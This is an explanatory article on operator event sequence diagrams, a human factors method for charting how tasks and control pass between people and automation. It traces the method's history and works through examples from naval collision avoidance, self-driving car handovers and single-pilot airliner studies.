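# Operator Event Sequence Diagrams: charting how control passes between people and automated systems

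## What the diagrams are and where they came from

An operator event sequence diagram (OESD) shows, in order, the steps that people and machines take when they do a job together. Each participant, or actor, has its own column, called a swim-lane, and time runs down the page. An actor can be a person, a machine, a display or even the surroundings. An arrow from one lane to another, called a connector, marks a point where information or control passes between them. Human factors engineers, who fit equipment and procedures to the people who use them, have drawn charts of this kind since about 1960.

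*Validating Operator Event Sequence Diagrams* (Stanton, Brown and colleagues, 2022) charts how a car driving itself along a motorway hands control to a driver who is playing a game on a tablet. The diagram has lanes for the driver, the vehicle, the handover dialogue and the environment. A recorded voice announces that the driver will soon have to take over. The driver hears it, stops playing, puts the tablet down, moves back into a driving position, looks at the road and answers that they are ready. If the car's speech system can't understand the answer, the message plays again. The driver's lane therefore contains six steps before control moves. The connectors matter as much as the steps. If the only warning were a light on the dashboard, the designer would have to draw an arrow from that light to a driver looking at a tablet, and then explain how the driver would notice it.

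A handover is any transfer of control from one actor to another, such as when a driver switches the automation on or takes back the wheel. Function allocation is the earlier decision about which tasks people do and which tasks machines do. A driver who takes back the wheel after playing a tablet game for twenty minutes may lack situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around the car and what is likely to happen next. The driver may also have mode confusion, which means being wrong about what the automation is doing or who is in control. For example, a driver might let go of the wheel in the mistaken belief that the car is steering.

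SAE International, a standards body, grades car automation from 0 to 5. At level 0 the person does all the driving. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. A level 4 car also drives itself only under certain conditions, but it can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds. A level 5 car can drive itself without those limits. Level 3 is awkward because the driver may have to take over after looking away. Stanton and colleagues list what that driver has to catch up on: the road, the weather, the other vehicles, any hazards, the state of their own car and what they must do next.

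### From therbligs to sequence diagrams

The method grew out of the study of factory work. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, American consultants who filmed and timed workers to find less wasteful ways of working, broke manual jobs down into basic units called therbligs, roughly their surname backwards. Their book *Applied Motion Study* lists search, find, select, grasp, position, assemble, use, disassemble, inspect and transport, among others. Later lists have seventeen or eighteen. The Gilbreths described these units as elements of a cycle of decisions as well as motions, and noted that elements of one cycle may overlap with elements of another. Both ideas reappear in the sequence diagram, which has symbols for decisions and places simultaneous steps side by side.

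Therbligs describe the work of one person's hands. For whole jobs involving many people, Gilbreth and Gilbreth (1921), in *Process Charts*, proposed "a device for visualizing a process as a means of improving it". They reasoned that every detail of a process affects the others, so a change to one step often doesn't fit if it is made without considering the rest. One of their charts follows a request to print some office forms. The storekeeper writes the requisition but has no authority to sign it, so it goes to a consulting engineer, then to an accountant and an assistant to the president, and then to the printing department, a stenographer, a buyer and a purchasing agent. The Gilbreths charted the existing process first and then the proposed one, and showed both charts to managers, foremen and some of the workers before anyone changed the work. Comparing charts of the old and new processes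 is still the most common use of the method.

By the middle of the twentieth century, process charts were ordinary engineering practice. A special committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers standardised therbligs, charts and symbols in *A.S.M.E. standard operation and flow process charts* (1947). The charts lacked a good way to deal with radar sets and computers, where what moves through the process is mostly information and a machine may make some of the decisions.

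In a short paper of March 1960, *Operational sequence diagrams*, F. A. Brooks described the diagrams as flow diagrams of information, decision and action, and argued that with their help "system operation can be codified simultaneously with hardware designs". An engineer laying out a control panel could see what the operator would have to do at it, and a project manager could compare designs with different degrees of automation before anyone built them. Martin Kurke published the first full account, *Operational sequence diagrams in system design*, in the journal *Human Factors* a year later.

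The Department of the Navy's *Human Factors Design Standards for the Fleet Ballistic Missile Weapon System* (1963), a handbook for the designers of missile submarines, retells Kurke's paper at length. It traces the diagrams to the process charts in motion-study textbooks, with two additions: PERT charts, which project managers used to plot events and their timing, and task analysis, which lists the discriminations, decisions and actions a person needs to operate a machine. The handbook presents the method favorably because Kurke worked, then or earlier, for Dunlap and Associates, the firm that supplied much of the handbook's material.

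### Avoiding a collision by hand and by computer

In Kurke's worked example, a ship has to keep clear of another. The crew must know what objects are nearby and how their own ship is moving relative to them. From this they work out the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance that will separate the two ships if neither changes course or speed. If that distance is too small, they pick an evasive manoeuvre that the rules of the road at sea allow, carry it out, and check that it worked.

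If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², at a distance of |**r** + **v**t|. A ship six nautical miles due north, with a relative velocity of 12 knots south and 2 knots east, will pass about one mile away in 29 minutes. An officer without a computer can get the same answer by marking successive radar positions on a plot and extending the line, but this takes time and care and has to be repeated after every change of course.

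In 1959 J. W. Campbell and H. E. Blank proposed a shipboard computer that would take over this work. Kurke drew one diagram for the traditional method and one for the proposed system. In the second diagram, the watch officer, who is in charge on the bridge at the time, has one lane. The computer, the officer's own ship and whatever it has to avoid have one each. The steps compare as follows.

| Stage | Traditional method | With the computer |
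|---|---|---|
| Another ship appears | The officer identifies it and makes a casual estimate of the threat | The officer identifies it and enters it into the computer |
| Judging the threat | The officer plots its relative course and evaluates the plot | The computer evaluates the threat continuously and raises an alarm; the officer finds on the display which ship is the cause |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | The officer decides on a new course and plots it | The officer estimates a new course or speed and enters it as a trial; the computer tests it |
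| Acting | The officer puts the ship on the new course | The officer orders the change after the display shows "OK" |
| Checking | The officer plots the other ship again and judges the threat afresh | The computer goes on evaluating |

Plotting disappears from the officer's lane and is replaced by two new tasks, entering data into the computer and reading its output. The officer no longer has to spot developing threats among the ships already entered because the alarm detects them, but a ship that nobody enters will not set off the alarm. Authority stays with the officer, who still chooses the manoeuvre and gives the command.

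The Department of the Navy concluded that the new sequence would take a fraction of the time and that the old one left more room for errors that designers could not easily remove. The second claim holds only "provided a correct entry is made", because in the diagram every later step in the computer's lane depends on the connector that brings the officer's entry across. The comparison was made entirely on paper, without timing officers using the two systems. The diagram was therefore a prediction, and Kurke's successors have mostly also used the method to make predictions.

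A chart with one path down the page needs a separate diagram for each possible choice, so Kurke added a second form that borrowed from computer programming. For example, the officer can try course G or course H. The computer combines the trial course with radar data on the other ship and data on the officer's own ship. Course G leads to another collision warning and the officer has to choose again, while course H leads to the safe indication and then the order to turn. Each element has a letter and is either active or not, so the analyst can rewrite the drawing as statements in symbolic logic, using "and" where two inputs are both required and "or" where either is enough.

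Once a sequence is in that form, an analyst can attach probabilities to it and compare allocations. In the Navy handbook's example, a system works only if six things go right, and their reliabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99 multiply to 0.788. The two values of 0.95 are for human steps, where a person errs one time in twenty. Replacing both steps with a single logic switch of reliability 0.99 raises the total to 0.864. A third design kept the people and added a component so that the system could work in more conditions. The handbook gave it a reliability of 0.904 and so preferred it to automation. All the inputs are assumptions, and the case for the switch depends heavily on the assumed human error rate. If people erred once in two hundred times instead of once in twenty, the switch would be no more reliable than the two human steps it replaced.

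Kurke's third form replaces the columns with a sketch of a control panel. A line connects the switches and lamps in the order the operator uses them, and it tangles if the layout sends the operator's hand and eye back and forth.

### Between allocation and layout

Naval engineers soon gave the diagrams a fixed place in system design. In 1968 a single specification for human engineering, MIL-H-46855, replaced the separate ones that the American armed services had used, and guides to carrying it out followed. Coburn (1973), in *Human Engineering Guide to Ship System Development*, starts with block diagrams of what the system must do and charts of how information flows through it. The next steps are to allocate functions between people and machines, do some further charting of each operator's station, and draw the operational sequence diagrams. Link analysis and the detailed design of controls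 and displays follow. A few years later Stein, in *The Role of Human Engineering in Naval Ship Design*, gave almost the same sequence and even the same sample diagram of two people talking over an intercom, so the two works belong to one tradition and are hardly independent evidence.

Stein warned engineers against naming equipment too early, because a name like "detector's console", unlike the function "detection", already implies that a person will sit at a screen and do the detecting. Engineers allocate functions by weighing what people and the available hardware and software can do against the speed, accuracy and load that the job requires. They need this allocation before they can decide which lanes to draw.

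The 1963 handbook shows how designers made such choices in practice. The Mark 84 fire control system on its submarines had to fire faster than any person could take in the information, so designers gave it an automatic firing mode. Equipment checks were less urgent and stayed more manual. Machines were also better for long watches, since human vigilance drops quickly after about half an hour. But the Department of the Navy allowed designers to give a task to a person who would do it worse than a machine, if that person was already aboard, cost less than the hardware and still met the requirement.

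Designers can use the sequence diagram to test a provisional allocation. An information flow chart follows the logic of the decisions wherever they occur and is better for finding gaps in that logic, while the sequence diagram shows where the decisions occur. Stein pointed out that this makes the sequence diagram good for finding operators with too much or too little to do and problems where one station depends on another. The intercom example has four lanes, one for each speaker and one for each set, and shows how much switch-pressing and signal conversion a message and its acknowledgement require.

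In link analysis, designers then score each interaction in the diagram for frequency and importance. They multiply the two scores to get the link's weight, and arrange panels and rooms so that heavy links are short. The order of steps is not strict. The 1963 handbook used sequence diagrams to decide allocations as well as to work out their consequences, and Stein expected engineers to keep revising the allocation as the design went on. If the diagram shows that an officer is overloaded, it makes sense to go back and move some of the work.

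The Navy also used the charts at the end of development. In *Human Factors in Field Testing*, Matheny, Patterson and Evans (1971) drew one for the tactical coordinator of the P-3C, an anti-submarine aircraft, and used it to choose the points in a mission at which testers should measure the coordinator's performance. The chart gave testers a written account of the steps the designer expected. Unless testers know these steps, they cannot tell when an operator has improvised, because a mission can succeed even if the operator did something quite different from what the designer had in mind.

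The later *MIL-STD-46855A* keeps this sequence, in which designers assign each function to software, hardware or a human operator and then analyse tasks and workload. *MIL-HDBK-46855 Revision A* (1999) includes a sample of Kurke's panel-sketch form.

### One method under several names

Brooks and Kurke wrote "operational sequence diagram", usually shortened to OSD. The Navy's 1963 handbook uses the same term in its text but has "operator sequence diagrams" under a drawing of the symbols, so the wording varied almost from the start. More recent authors, including Stanton and colleagues, prefer "operator event sequence diagram", and some sources use "operational event sequence diagram". All these names refer to the same method. Stein describes a separate column for each operator or piece of equipment, with time running down the page, and Stanton and colleagues describe the same layout more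 than forty years later. Individual diagrams vary a great deal in detail and form, but the name used does not indicate which form a diagram takes.

Without the word "operator", however, an event sequence diagram is a different thing, a risk analysis tool familiar in the nuclear, aviation and space industries. The National Academies' *Event Sequence Diagram Method and Risk Scenario Development*, an appendix to a study of ship accidents and oil spills in the Aleutian Islands, explains it with a small example. The sequence starts when something goes wrong, called the initiating event. If System 1 works, all is well. If it fails, a person has to act. If the person fails, there is an accident; if the person succeeds, the outcome depends on whether System 2 works. The diagram has four paths, two ending in success and two in failure.

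Analysts can put numbers on such a tree. Write s₁ and s₂ for the chances that the two systems work when called on, and h for the chance that the person acts correctly. After the initiating event, the probability of an accident is

(1 − s₁) × [(1 − h) + h × (1 − s₂)].

If System 1 fails once in a hundred times, the person once in ten and System 2 once in twenty, the probability of an accident is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 1.5 accidents per thousand initiating events.

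Like the risk diagram, Kurke's logic diagrams branch, and the Navy multiplied reliabilities along them too, but they show more of what people do. The risk diagram reduces everything the crew does to a single box with two outcomes, yes and no. It has no lane for the officer and does not show what the officer could see, who passed on the warning or how long the reply took. An analyst who wanted to know why the crew fails one time in ten could draw an operator event sequence diagram of the steps inside that box.

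## How to read and draw a diagram

### Lanes, time and arrows

Analysts have some choice in how they divide a system into swim-lanes. In *The use of operational event sequence diagrams and work domain analysis techniques*, a study of single-pilot airliners, Huddlestone, Sears and Harris (2017) give each person and each machine a separate lane. Analysts can also split one machine across several lanes, as Stanton and colleagues did when they gave the car's spoken dialogue its own lane.

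Steps drawn at the same height happen at the same moment. The vertical axis usually gives only the order of events, so an inch of paper might cover half a second in one place and ten minutes in another. Analysts who care about durations add a column of clock times. *Human Factors Design Methods Review* (Salmon, Stanton and Walker, 2003), a guide for designers of command and control systems, recommends starting the drawing with a timeline and entering each event against it. Without a timeline, a reader can see that a driver puts down a tablet before looking at the road, but not whether there is enough time to do both.

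Each person has a lane, so it is easy to show two people working at the same time. It is harder to show one person doing two things at once, and Stanton and colleagues suggest that a driver might need more than one lane.

An arrow within a lane leads to that actor's next step. Older diagrams put a letter on each connector between lanes to show how the link works. In Coburn's intercom diagram, the caller presses a talk switch (M, a mechanical link) and speaks (S, a sound link). The caller's set converts the sound into a signal and sends it to the other set (E, an electrical link), which turns it back into sound for the listener (S). The key also has V, for a visual link. Salmon and colleagues add letters for touch, walking and delivery by hand. The letters help in checking a design because a visual link works only if the receiver is looking in the right direction, and a walking link needs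 somebody who is free to leave their post.

### Symbols old and new

The symbol around a step shows what kind of step it is. Analysts have never settled on one set of symbols. The table compares two older keys, Coburn's and the one that Salmon and colleagues reproduce, with newer ones from Huddlestone and colleagues and from Stanton and colleagues.

| Symbol | What the actor does | Older keys | Recent keys |
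|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Carries out a step of any kind | Both, as "operation" | Both |
| Decision | Chooses between two or more ways to go on | Both | Both |
| Receipt | Takes in information or an object | Both | Stanton and colleagues only |
| Speech | Says something or plays a sound | Neither, but Coburn has "transmission" for sending anything | Both, as "voice communication" or "audio output" |
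| Display | Shows information | Neither | Both |
| Manual input | Enters something by hand, for example on a keypad | Neither | Huddlestone and colleagues only |
| Manual operation | Does some other job by hand | Neither | Both |
| Delay | Waits | Both | Huddlestone and colleagues only |
| Inspection | Checks or monitors something | Both | Neither |
| Storage | Keeps information or an object | Both | Neither |
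| Transport | Moves something from place to place | Salmon and colleagues only | Neither |
| Terminator | Starts or ends the sequence | Neither | Huddlestone and colleagues only |

Salmon and colleagues list eight older symbols. Six are process-chart symbols, including one for a combined step such as inspecting a part while working on it, and the other two, receipt and decision, are additions. The recent keys borrow from ordinary flowcharts, where a rectangle is a process, a diamond is a decision and a bar with rounded ends is a terminator. Manual input is a box with a sloping top, and manual operation is a box that narrows towards the bottom. Huddlestone and colleagues also have a symbol for a document and one labelled "connector". In flowcharts, a connector is usually a small circle where a line breaks off to continue elsewhere, such as on the next page, so it shouldn't be confused with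 the arrows between lanes.

The older symbols did not distinguish manual steps from automatic ones, at least in the Navy's guides of the 1970s. Coburn's key, which Stein also uses, has a single symbol for all operations and another for all decisions. The lane shows whether a person or a machine is acting. The link letter M doesn't show which, since it stands for "mechanical or manual". Stein's information flow chart has no lanes, so it has separate symbols for human and machine operations and for human and machine decisions. Other military versions may have differed.

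The recent keys have a symbol for work done by hand but none for automatic work, which goes in the general process box along with anything a person does without using their hands. Some information also moves from the arrow to the box. Where Coburn would draw a transmission and write S on the arrow leaving it, Stanton and colleagues draw an audio output. The newer symbols are easier to read, but they describe only the sending end. A display symbol in the machine's lane shows that the machine put something on a screen, but the reader has to look for a receipt in the person's lane to find out whether the designer expected anyone to see it.

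Dropping the inspection symbol is harder to justify, because people who work with automation spend much of their time monitoring it. Huddlestone and colleagues list "inspections or checks" among the things to find out about a task, but have to draw them with a different symbol.

### Drawing a diagram

An analyst first decides where the scenario begins and ends. One scenario from Huddlestone and colleagues begins with an aircraft taxiing after landing and ends when it has parked at the gate. Stanton and colleagues drew a whole cycle, from manual driving to automation and back, so that their diagrams included what the driver was doing before the car requested help. The analyst also has to set the conditions. A single diagram has little room for branches, so Coburn advised drawing a separate one for each mode of operation, type of threat, level of manning or equipment failure of interest. The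 analyst therefore has to decide early which few situations to diagram.

The next step is to list the actors, including any display or remote colleague that supplies information, because an actor without a lane can't send or receive anything in the diagram.

If the system already exists, the analyst can gather the tasks by watching people use it, reading the operating procedures and interviewing the staff. Salmon and colleagues recommend recording video or audio as well. If the system hasn't been built, the analyst has to work from a projected flow of tasks. Stanton and colleagues held two workshops where psychologists, human factors engineers, computer scientists and automotive engineers discussed what the driver and the automation should each do. They turned the discussions into storyboards and drew the lanes from those.

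Salmon and colleagues advise organising this material into a task analysis before drawing anything. The analysis should cover actions, decisions, inspections, information sent and received, things stored or moved, and periods when nothing happens. An analyst could easily miss these periods when working from a procedures manual, since manuals mostly list things to do. The analyst then gives each item a symbol and places it in its actor's lane at the right height.

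The next step is to draw the arrows. Coburn's rule for a related chart of inputs and outputs is that every operation should have at least one output, "or else why perform the operation in the first place?", and every decision should have at least one new input. Applying this rule to a sequence diagram reveals steps that make no difference to anyone and choices that an actor has to make without new information.

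Decisions and loops complete the drawing. Stein requires every path in an information flow chart to loop back or reach a valid exit, and the same rule suits a sequence diagram. In Coburn's intercom diagram, for example, the listener hears the report, decides whether it came through properly, and either asks for a repeat or acknowledges it.

Finally, people who know the work should check the diagram. Huddlestone and colleagues took experienced test pilots and senior airline captains through the tasks in interviews and debriefings. These pilots had helped devise the scenarios, so they were better placed to catch a wrong step than to notice that the analysts had chosen the wrong situation. Stanton and colleagues compared each draft with the storyboards and discussed it within the team. This kind of check can show that a diagram matches the designers' intentions, but not that drivers will behave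 as it shows. The team later tested drivers' behaviour in simulators.

Salmon and colleagues found no data on how long the method takes to learn or apply, but judged that both times would be high. They rated the training time for process charts as low, although the two methods share most of their symbols and both begin with observation and interviews. Operator event sequence diagrams are presumably harder because the analyst must track several actors at once. Pen and paper are enough for the drawing.

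Salmon and colleagues list several advantages: the diagrams show actions, decisions, timing and transmissions together, relate tasks to the technology and the members of a team, and are "extremely useful" for allocating tasks. They also say the diagrams have high face validity, which means only that they look like a sensible way to represent the work. In 2003 the reviewers found no data on whether two analysts would draw the same diagram, or on any other kind of validity.

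Most of the drawbacks in the review are about size. Large tasks take a long time to chart, the page gets cluttered, and with enough actors it may become impossible to draw anything coherent. Huddlestone and colleagues add that the diagrams can't show how much mental effort a step takes. Reading back a radio frequency and working out where the aircraft is in fog might each take up one box, so counting the boxes in a lane is a poor way to measure workload. Salmon and colleagues cite a textbook by Sanders and McCormick which suggests that developing the diagram may matter more than the finished product, since the analyst has to understand every task to draw it.

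### A car handover, line by line

Stanton and colleagues publish an excerpt that covers the start of a handover from car to driver. It begins after the car's sensors have detected that the driver will have to take over. Phase A gets the driver ready, and Phase B begins a dialogue meant to restore the driver's situation awareness. The line numbers in this table are added for reference.

| Line | Actor | Step | What follows |
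|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase A** | | | |
| 1 | Vehicle, through the handover dialogue | Announces that the driver will have to take over | Sound passes to the driver |
| 2 | Driver | Receives the message | Line 3 |
| 3 | Driver | Stops using the tablet | Line 4 |
| 4 | Driver | Puts the tablet down | Line 5 |
| 5 | Driver | Moves back into a driving position | Line 6 |
| 6 | Driver | Pays attention to the road | Line 7 |
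| 7 | Driver | Says that they are ready | Speech passes to the vehicle |
| 8 | Vehicle | Detects the answer | If the answer is unclear or negative, back to line 1; otherwise line 9 |
| **Phase B** | | | |
| 9 | Vehicle | Generates hazard information from its navigational data | Line 10 |
| 10 | Vehicle, through the handover dialogue | Speaks the hazard information | Sound passes to the driver |
| 11 | Driver | Receives the hazard information | Line 12 |
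| 12 | Driver | Says it aloud | Speech passes to the vehicle |
| 13 | Vehicle | Responds to the answer | If unclear, asks the driver to repeat it; if wrong, tells the driver so and asks for another try; if correct, goes on to lane information |

The driver prepares to drive in lines 3 to 6, which all stay in the driver's lane. The designers assumed that the driver would speak last, but the vehicle detects only the spoken answer at line 7. A driver who said "ready" with the tablet still in hand would therefore reach Phase B just as quickly as one who had done everything in order.

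Line 6 shows the effect of choosing one symbol over another. Stanton and colleagues describe paying attention to the road as one of a series of manual actions, like putting down the tablet, but Coburn's symbol for inspecting or monitoring would have suited attention better. The difference matters to a designer because a camera or pressure sensor might confirm that the driver has put the tablet down and sat up, but attention is much harder to detect.

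Phase B has a similar gap. The driver hears about a hazard and repeats the words, but no step in the excerpt has the driver look for it. The driver could repeat the words perfectly from short-term memory while looking at the dashboard. A designer could add a step in which the driver finds the hazard, but would then have to decide what evidence that the driver has found it should pass to the vehicle.

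The loops handle failures differently in the two phases. In Phase A, a driver who mumbles and a driver who says "no" both hear the original announcement again. Repeating it makes sense for the driver who mumbled, but the one who said "no" may have had a reason, and hearing the same message won't remove it. Phase B has separate replies for unclear and wrong answers.

Neither loop has a limit in the published account, so a driver who has fallen asleep could keep the sequence at line 1 indefinitely. The loop satisfies Stein's requirement because the path goes round again, but in a moving car the loop also needs an exit, such as a maximum number of repeats or a time limit, followed by a step in which the car slows down and stops.

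### The same handover in other notations

Operator Event Sequence Diagrams most closely resemble the sequence diagrams of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of diagrams used mainly in software design. Both place the participants side by side, give each a vertical lifeline, and run time down the page. The arrows in a UML sequence diagram represent messages, and the diagram focuses on their order, according to IBM's introduction.

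A UML sequence diagram of the excerpt would have four main messages: the announcement, "ready", the hazard information and the driver's repetition of it. Putting down the tablet sends no message to the car. The modeller could draw it as a message from the driver to the driver, but someone designing the car's software would have little reason to. The diagram would therefore omit most of Phase A.

In exchange, the UML diagram is more exact about whether the sender of a message waits for a response. Oracle's guide calls a message synchronous if the sender waits and asynchronous if it carries on. The car's announcement is synchronous in this dialogue, because the hazard information can't begin until the driver has answered. The plain arrow in an operator event sequence diagram doesn't show this distinction, so a reader has to infer it from the steps that follow.

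UML also handles repetition more neatly. In an operator event sequence diagram, a loop is usually an arrow back up the page, against the direction of time, so the second announcement sits above the answer that caused it. The guide *Sequence Diagrams* instead draws a frame around the repeated messages and writes the condition for repeating them inside. Another kind of frame, which *Sequence Diagrams Reference* lists under "alternatives", could hold the separate replies to an unclear answer and a wrong one. A UML diagram can also include the missing time limit, as in IONOS's *sequence diagram*, where a cash machine returns the card if the customer doesn't enter a PIN in time.

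Two further features would help to show who is in control. *Sequence Diagrams* explains that a thin bar on a lifeline marks when a participant is performing an operation, so a bar down the car's lifeline could show that the car is steering throughout the conversation. The published account of the excerpt mentions that the car is in automated mode but gives no step for the driving. The modeller could also write a condition such as "automation in control" on the lifeline wherever it must be true, which is useful for a designer worried about mode confusion. *Sequence Diagrams Reference* calls such a condition a state invariant.

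UML activity diagrams look more like flowcharts. They can have swim-lanes, and they would show every step in the table, including those the driver performs in silence. The conditions at lines 8 and 13 would go in square brackets beside the arrows. But in the notation that *Activity Diagram* describes, every action has the same round-cornered rectangle, so hearing the announcement, moving the seat and generating hazard information would look alike unless the modeller distinguished them in the labels. An analyst using the human factors symbols has to decide whether a step is speech, a display or a manual operation, and may then discover that nobody has specified how the driver will get the message.

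The Systems Modeling Language (SysML) adapts UML for systems that include hardware and people as well as software. Its activity diagrams can show continuous flows and their rates, which would suit steering better than a row of separate boxes. But they don't require the modeller to specify which of the driver's senses a message depends on, either.

Position on the page also matters less in UML. According to the notation guide *Guida Notazioni UML 14*, most of the information is in which symbols are connected, and little is in their size or placement. A sequence diagram with a measured time axis is an exception. The same guide assumes that engineers draw with a tool that builds a model of the system as they go. This helps a car maker that wants its diagrams to agree with its software. But a drawing on paper is quicker to change in a workshop, and psychologists and drivers can read it without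 learning UML.

Hierarchical task analysis starts from a goal and divides it into smaller goals until it reaches individual operations. Each level has a plan, which gives the order of the parts and the conditions for doing them. For the driver's side of the excerpt, it might look like this:

- **0. Prepare to take back control.** Plan: do 1, then 2.
- **1. Get ready to drive.** Plan: do 1.1 to 1.6 in order; if the announcement comes again, answer it again.
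  - 1.1 Hear the announcement
  - 1.2 Stop using the tablet
  - 1.3 Put the tablet down
  - 1.4 Move into a driving position
  - 1.5 Look at the road
  - 1.6 Say "ready"
- **2. Confirm the hazard.** Plan: do 2.1, then 2.2; if the car asks for another answer, repeat 2.2.
  - 2.1 Hear the hazard information
  - 2.2 Say it aloud

The list makes the purpose of each step clearer than the lanes do. Putting down the tablet is part of getting ready to drive, so a designer who wanted to remove that step would know which goal to check. The list also takes up much less space. But the car appears only in the conditions of the plans, and the list doesn't show that the driver's answer is the only thing the car detects. The analyst could write a second hierarchy for the car, but would then need a way to show where the two connect.

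Salmon and colleagues recommend doing a hierarchical task analysis first, then converting each step into a symbol in the sequence diagram. Their task list for landing an airliner breaks the work down as far as checking the flap setting (3.3.1) and moving the flap lever (3.3.2). To turn this list into a sequence diagram, an analyst would still have to find out which pilot does each step, which instrument shows the setting, and what the other pilot is doing at the time.

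## Replacing the second pilot in an airliner

Before each flight, an airliner's captain decides which of the two pilots will fly. The flying pilot handles the controls, while the monitoring pilot checks the flying pilot's actions, reads out checklists and usually works the radio. Either pilot can do either job from either seat. In the mid-twentieth century, the same work took a crew of five, which also included a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Automation has since taken over much of what those three did, and manufacturers and researchers are now studying whether it could also replace the monitoring pilot.

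Sequence diagrams suit this question because the monitoring pilot already has a lane. An analyst who wants to remove that pilot has to move each box in the lane to another lane or show that its task is unnecessary.

### The case for a single pilot

The original motive for replacing the second pilot was cost. Harris (2023), in *Single Pilot Airline Operations*, puts pilots at almost 7% of an airline's operating costs and cites estimates that removing one of the two would make a flight 2% to 4% cheaper. Over an aircraft's 25-year life, the saving would be $1.25 million to $4.38 million, or only $50,000 to $175,000 a year. Airlines also worry about hiring. Boeing expects them to need 612,000 new pilots between 2021 and 2040.

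Designs differ in who or what takes over from the second pilot. One approach puts more automation on board. Research systems of the 1990s, such as the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), compared the pilot's inputs with the aircraft's state and position and flagged unexpected differences. They had limited success on the computers of the time. The other approach, which Harris proposed in 2007, moves the second pilot to a ground station and relies mostly on technology already used in single-seat military aircraft and drones. The ground pilot helps when the workload is high or something goes wrong, and can control the aircraft remotely if the pilot on board collapses. Harris regards the two approaches as ends of a continuum, since even a highly automated airliner would need support from the ground.

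A ground pilot saves money only by looking after several aircraft. NASA researchers first imagined one "super-dispatcher" overseeing 20 aircraft, and later 12. Huddlestone and colleagues note that the second figure came from conceptual analyses, without supporting data. Another proposal is a "harbour pilot", who knows the airspace around one airport and helps each aircraft arrive and depart. Harris calculated that a single low-cost airline at one busy regional airport would need at least six of them on every shift.

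Stanton, Harris and Starr (2015), in *The future flight deck*, also question how much the second pilot contributes. A captain spends effort coordinating with a colleague, so having two pilots doesn't halve the work. They cite figures from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority showing that poor crew coordination contributed to nearly 23% of fatal jet accidents. In 27% of accidents the crew had lost track of where the aircraft was, which a monitoring pilot ought to notice. Observers on routine flights found that one or both pilots missed more than half of all errors.

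These figures are weaker than they look, because "one or both" includes errors that one of the pilots caught, and accident records leave out every flight on which the second pilot spotted a mistake and no accident followed. Stanton and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many such flights there are.

### Two diagrams of the same take-off

Harris, Stanton and Starr (2015), in *Spot the difference*, applied the method to take-off, when the flying pilot would normally rely heavily on the second pilot. They compared the usual sequence with one for a design in which a single pilot flies with advanced automation. Some of the second pilot's tasks could pass to automated assistance on the flight deck. Others became redundant, and Harris and colleagues argue that other formal methods of function allocation cannot identify such redundant tasks.

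This is probably because many of those methods start from a list of functions, compare how well people and machines would perform each one, and assign every function to one or the other. In a sequence diagram, arrows also connect each task to others. If a task exists only to send something to the second pilot, its arrow leads nowhere once that pilot's lane is removed, which makes the redundant task much harder to overlook. "Cannot" is probably too strong, though, because an analyst reading through a hierarchical task analysis could also strike out the goals that concern crew coordination.

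A task with a loose arrow may still be useful. On many airliners the monitoring pilot calls out a speed such as 80 or 100 knots during the take-off run, and the flying pilot checks it and replies. This exchange lets the pilots compare the airspeed displays on the two sides of the cockpit, and silence from the flying pilot is an early sign that something is wrong with that pilot. If an automatic voice makes the call, nobody is waiting for the reply, and an analyst might delete it and lose both checks. Before deleting a task, an analyst has to know everything it was for, and the diagram may not record that.

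Harris and colleagues, including Stanton, describe the method as easy to apply. But Stanton also co-wrote the 2003 review that judged that it takes a long time to learn and use, so it may be easy only for people who have used it for years.

### Taxiing to the gate in poor visibility

Huddlestone and colleagues examined taxiing to the gate after landing. They drew the sequence for two pilots, listed the problems a pilot would face alone, and then redrew the sequence with new equipment and a ground pilot.

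Taxiing can be difficult. In poor visibility the flying pilot has to watch for centreline markings, junctions and signs, and may not be able to look down at a map. The pilots of a Boeing 757-200 sit 3.7 metres ahead of the nose wheel and 22 metres ahead of the main wheels, so they have to roll past the start of a turn before steering into it. A pilot in the left seat can't see the right wing. Air traffic control is supposed to keep taxiing aircraft apart, but another crew may have taken a wrong turning in the fog.

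The monitoring pilot handles much of this. When air traffic control gives the crew a route, the monitoring pilot usually writes it down, finds the airport chart and traces the route with a finger while the flying pilot checks it. As the aircraft moves, the monitoring pilot compares its heading and speed with the chart, and contacts air traffic control if the crew get lost. The monitoring pilot can also watch the right-hand side for obstacles and other aircraft that the flying pilot would miss.

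Meanwhile the monitoring pilot works through the after-landing checklist. Doing this while taxiing shortens the stop at the gate. It can also save fuel, because some airliners can taxi on one engine. The crew then have to start a small auxiliary power unit to replace the generator on the engine they shut down. Another item is switching off the weather radar, which would otherwise expose ground staff to its emissions.

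The table shows where each task goes in the one-pilot version.

| Monitoring pilot's task | Who or what does it with one pilot | New demand |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the route | The pilot enters it on a satellite-navigation map, and the ground pilot checks the entry on a copy of the display | The pilot has to select the display and enter the route, unless air traffic control can send it by data link |
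| Following progress | A head-up display shows the pilot where to turn, and the ground pilot watches the map | The aircraft needs a working link to the ground |
| Lookout | The pilot uses infrared images and a proximity alarm like a car's parking sensors | The pilot has to watch both sides |
| After-landing checklist | The pilot does the essential items before moving off and the rest at the gate, while the ground pilot monitors on copies of the system displays | The aircraft has to stand still after leaving the runway |
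| Talking to the flying pilot | The ground pilot uses a radio channel | The ground pilot's microphone has to select the right aircraft |

The diagrams show how removing a pilot makes the sequence of tasks longer. With two pilots, the checklist boxes sit beside the taxiing boxes because the pilots do these tasks at the same time. A single pilot has to do one after the other, so the boxes are stacked vertically and the sequence gets longer. Huddlestone and colleagues considered having the pilot finish the whole checklist before taxiing, but airports would then need a holding area near the runway for the waiting aircraft. Their shorter checklist keeps only the items needed for taxiing and a safe arrival, such as starting the auxiliary power unit and switching off the radar.

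The remaining pilot's job also grows. Most of the monitoring pilot's work is checking, surveillance and monitoring, and much of it can pass to the ground pilot or to automation. But the pilot on board becomes responsible for all the looking outside, with sensors to help, and has to set up the new displays. Huddlestone and colleagues recommend that the automation give its warnings by sound so that the pilot can keep looking outside. The pilot then has to listen to alarms, air traffic control and the ground pilot, sometimes all at once.

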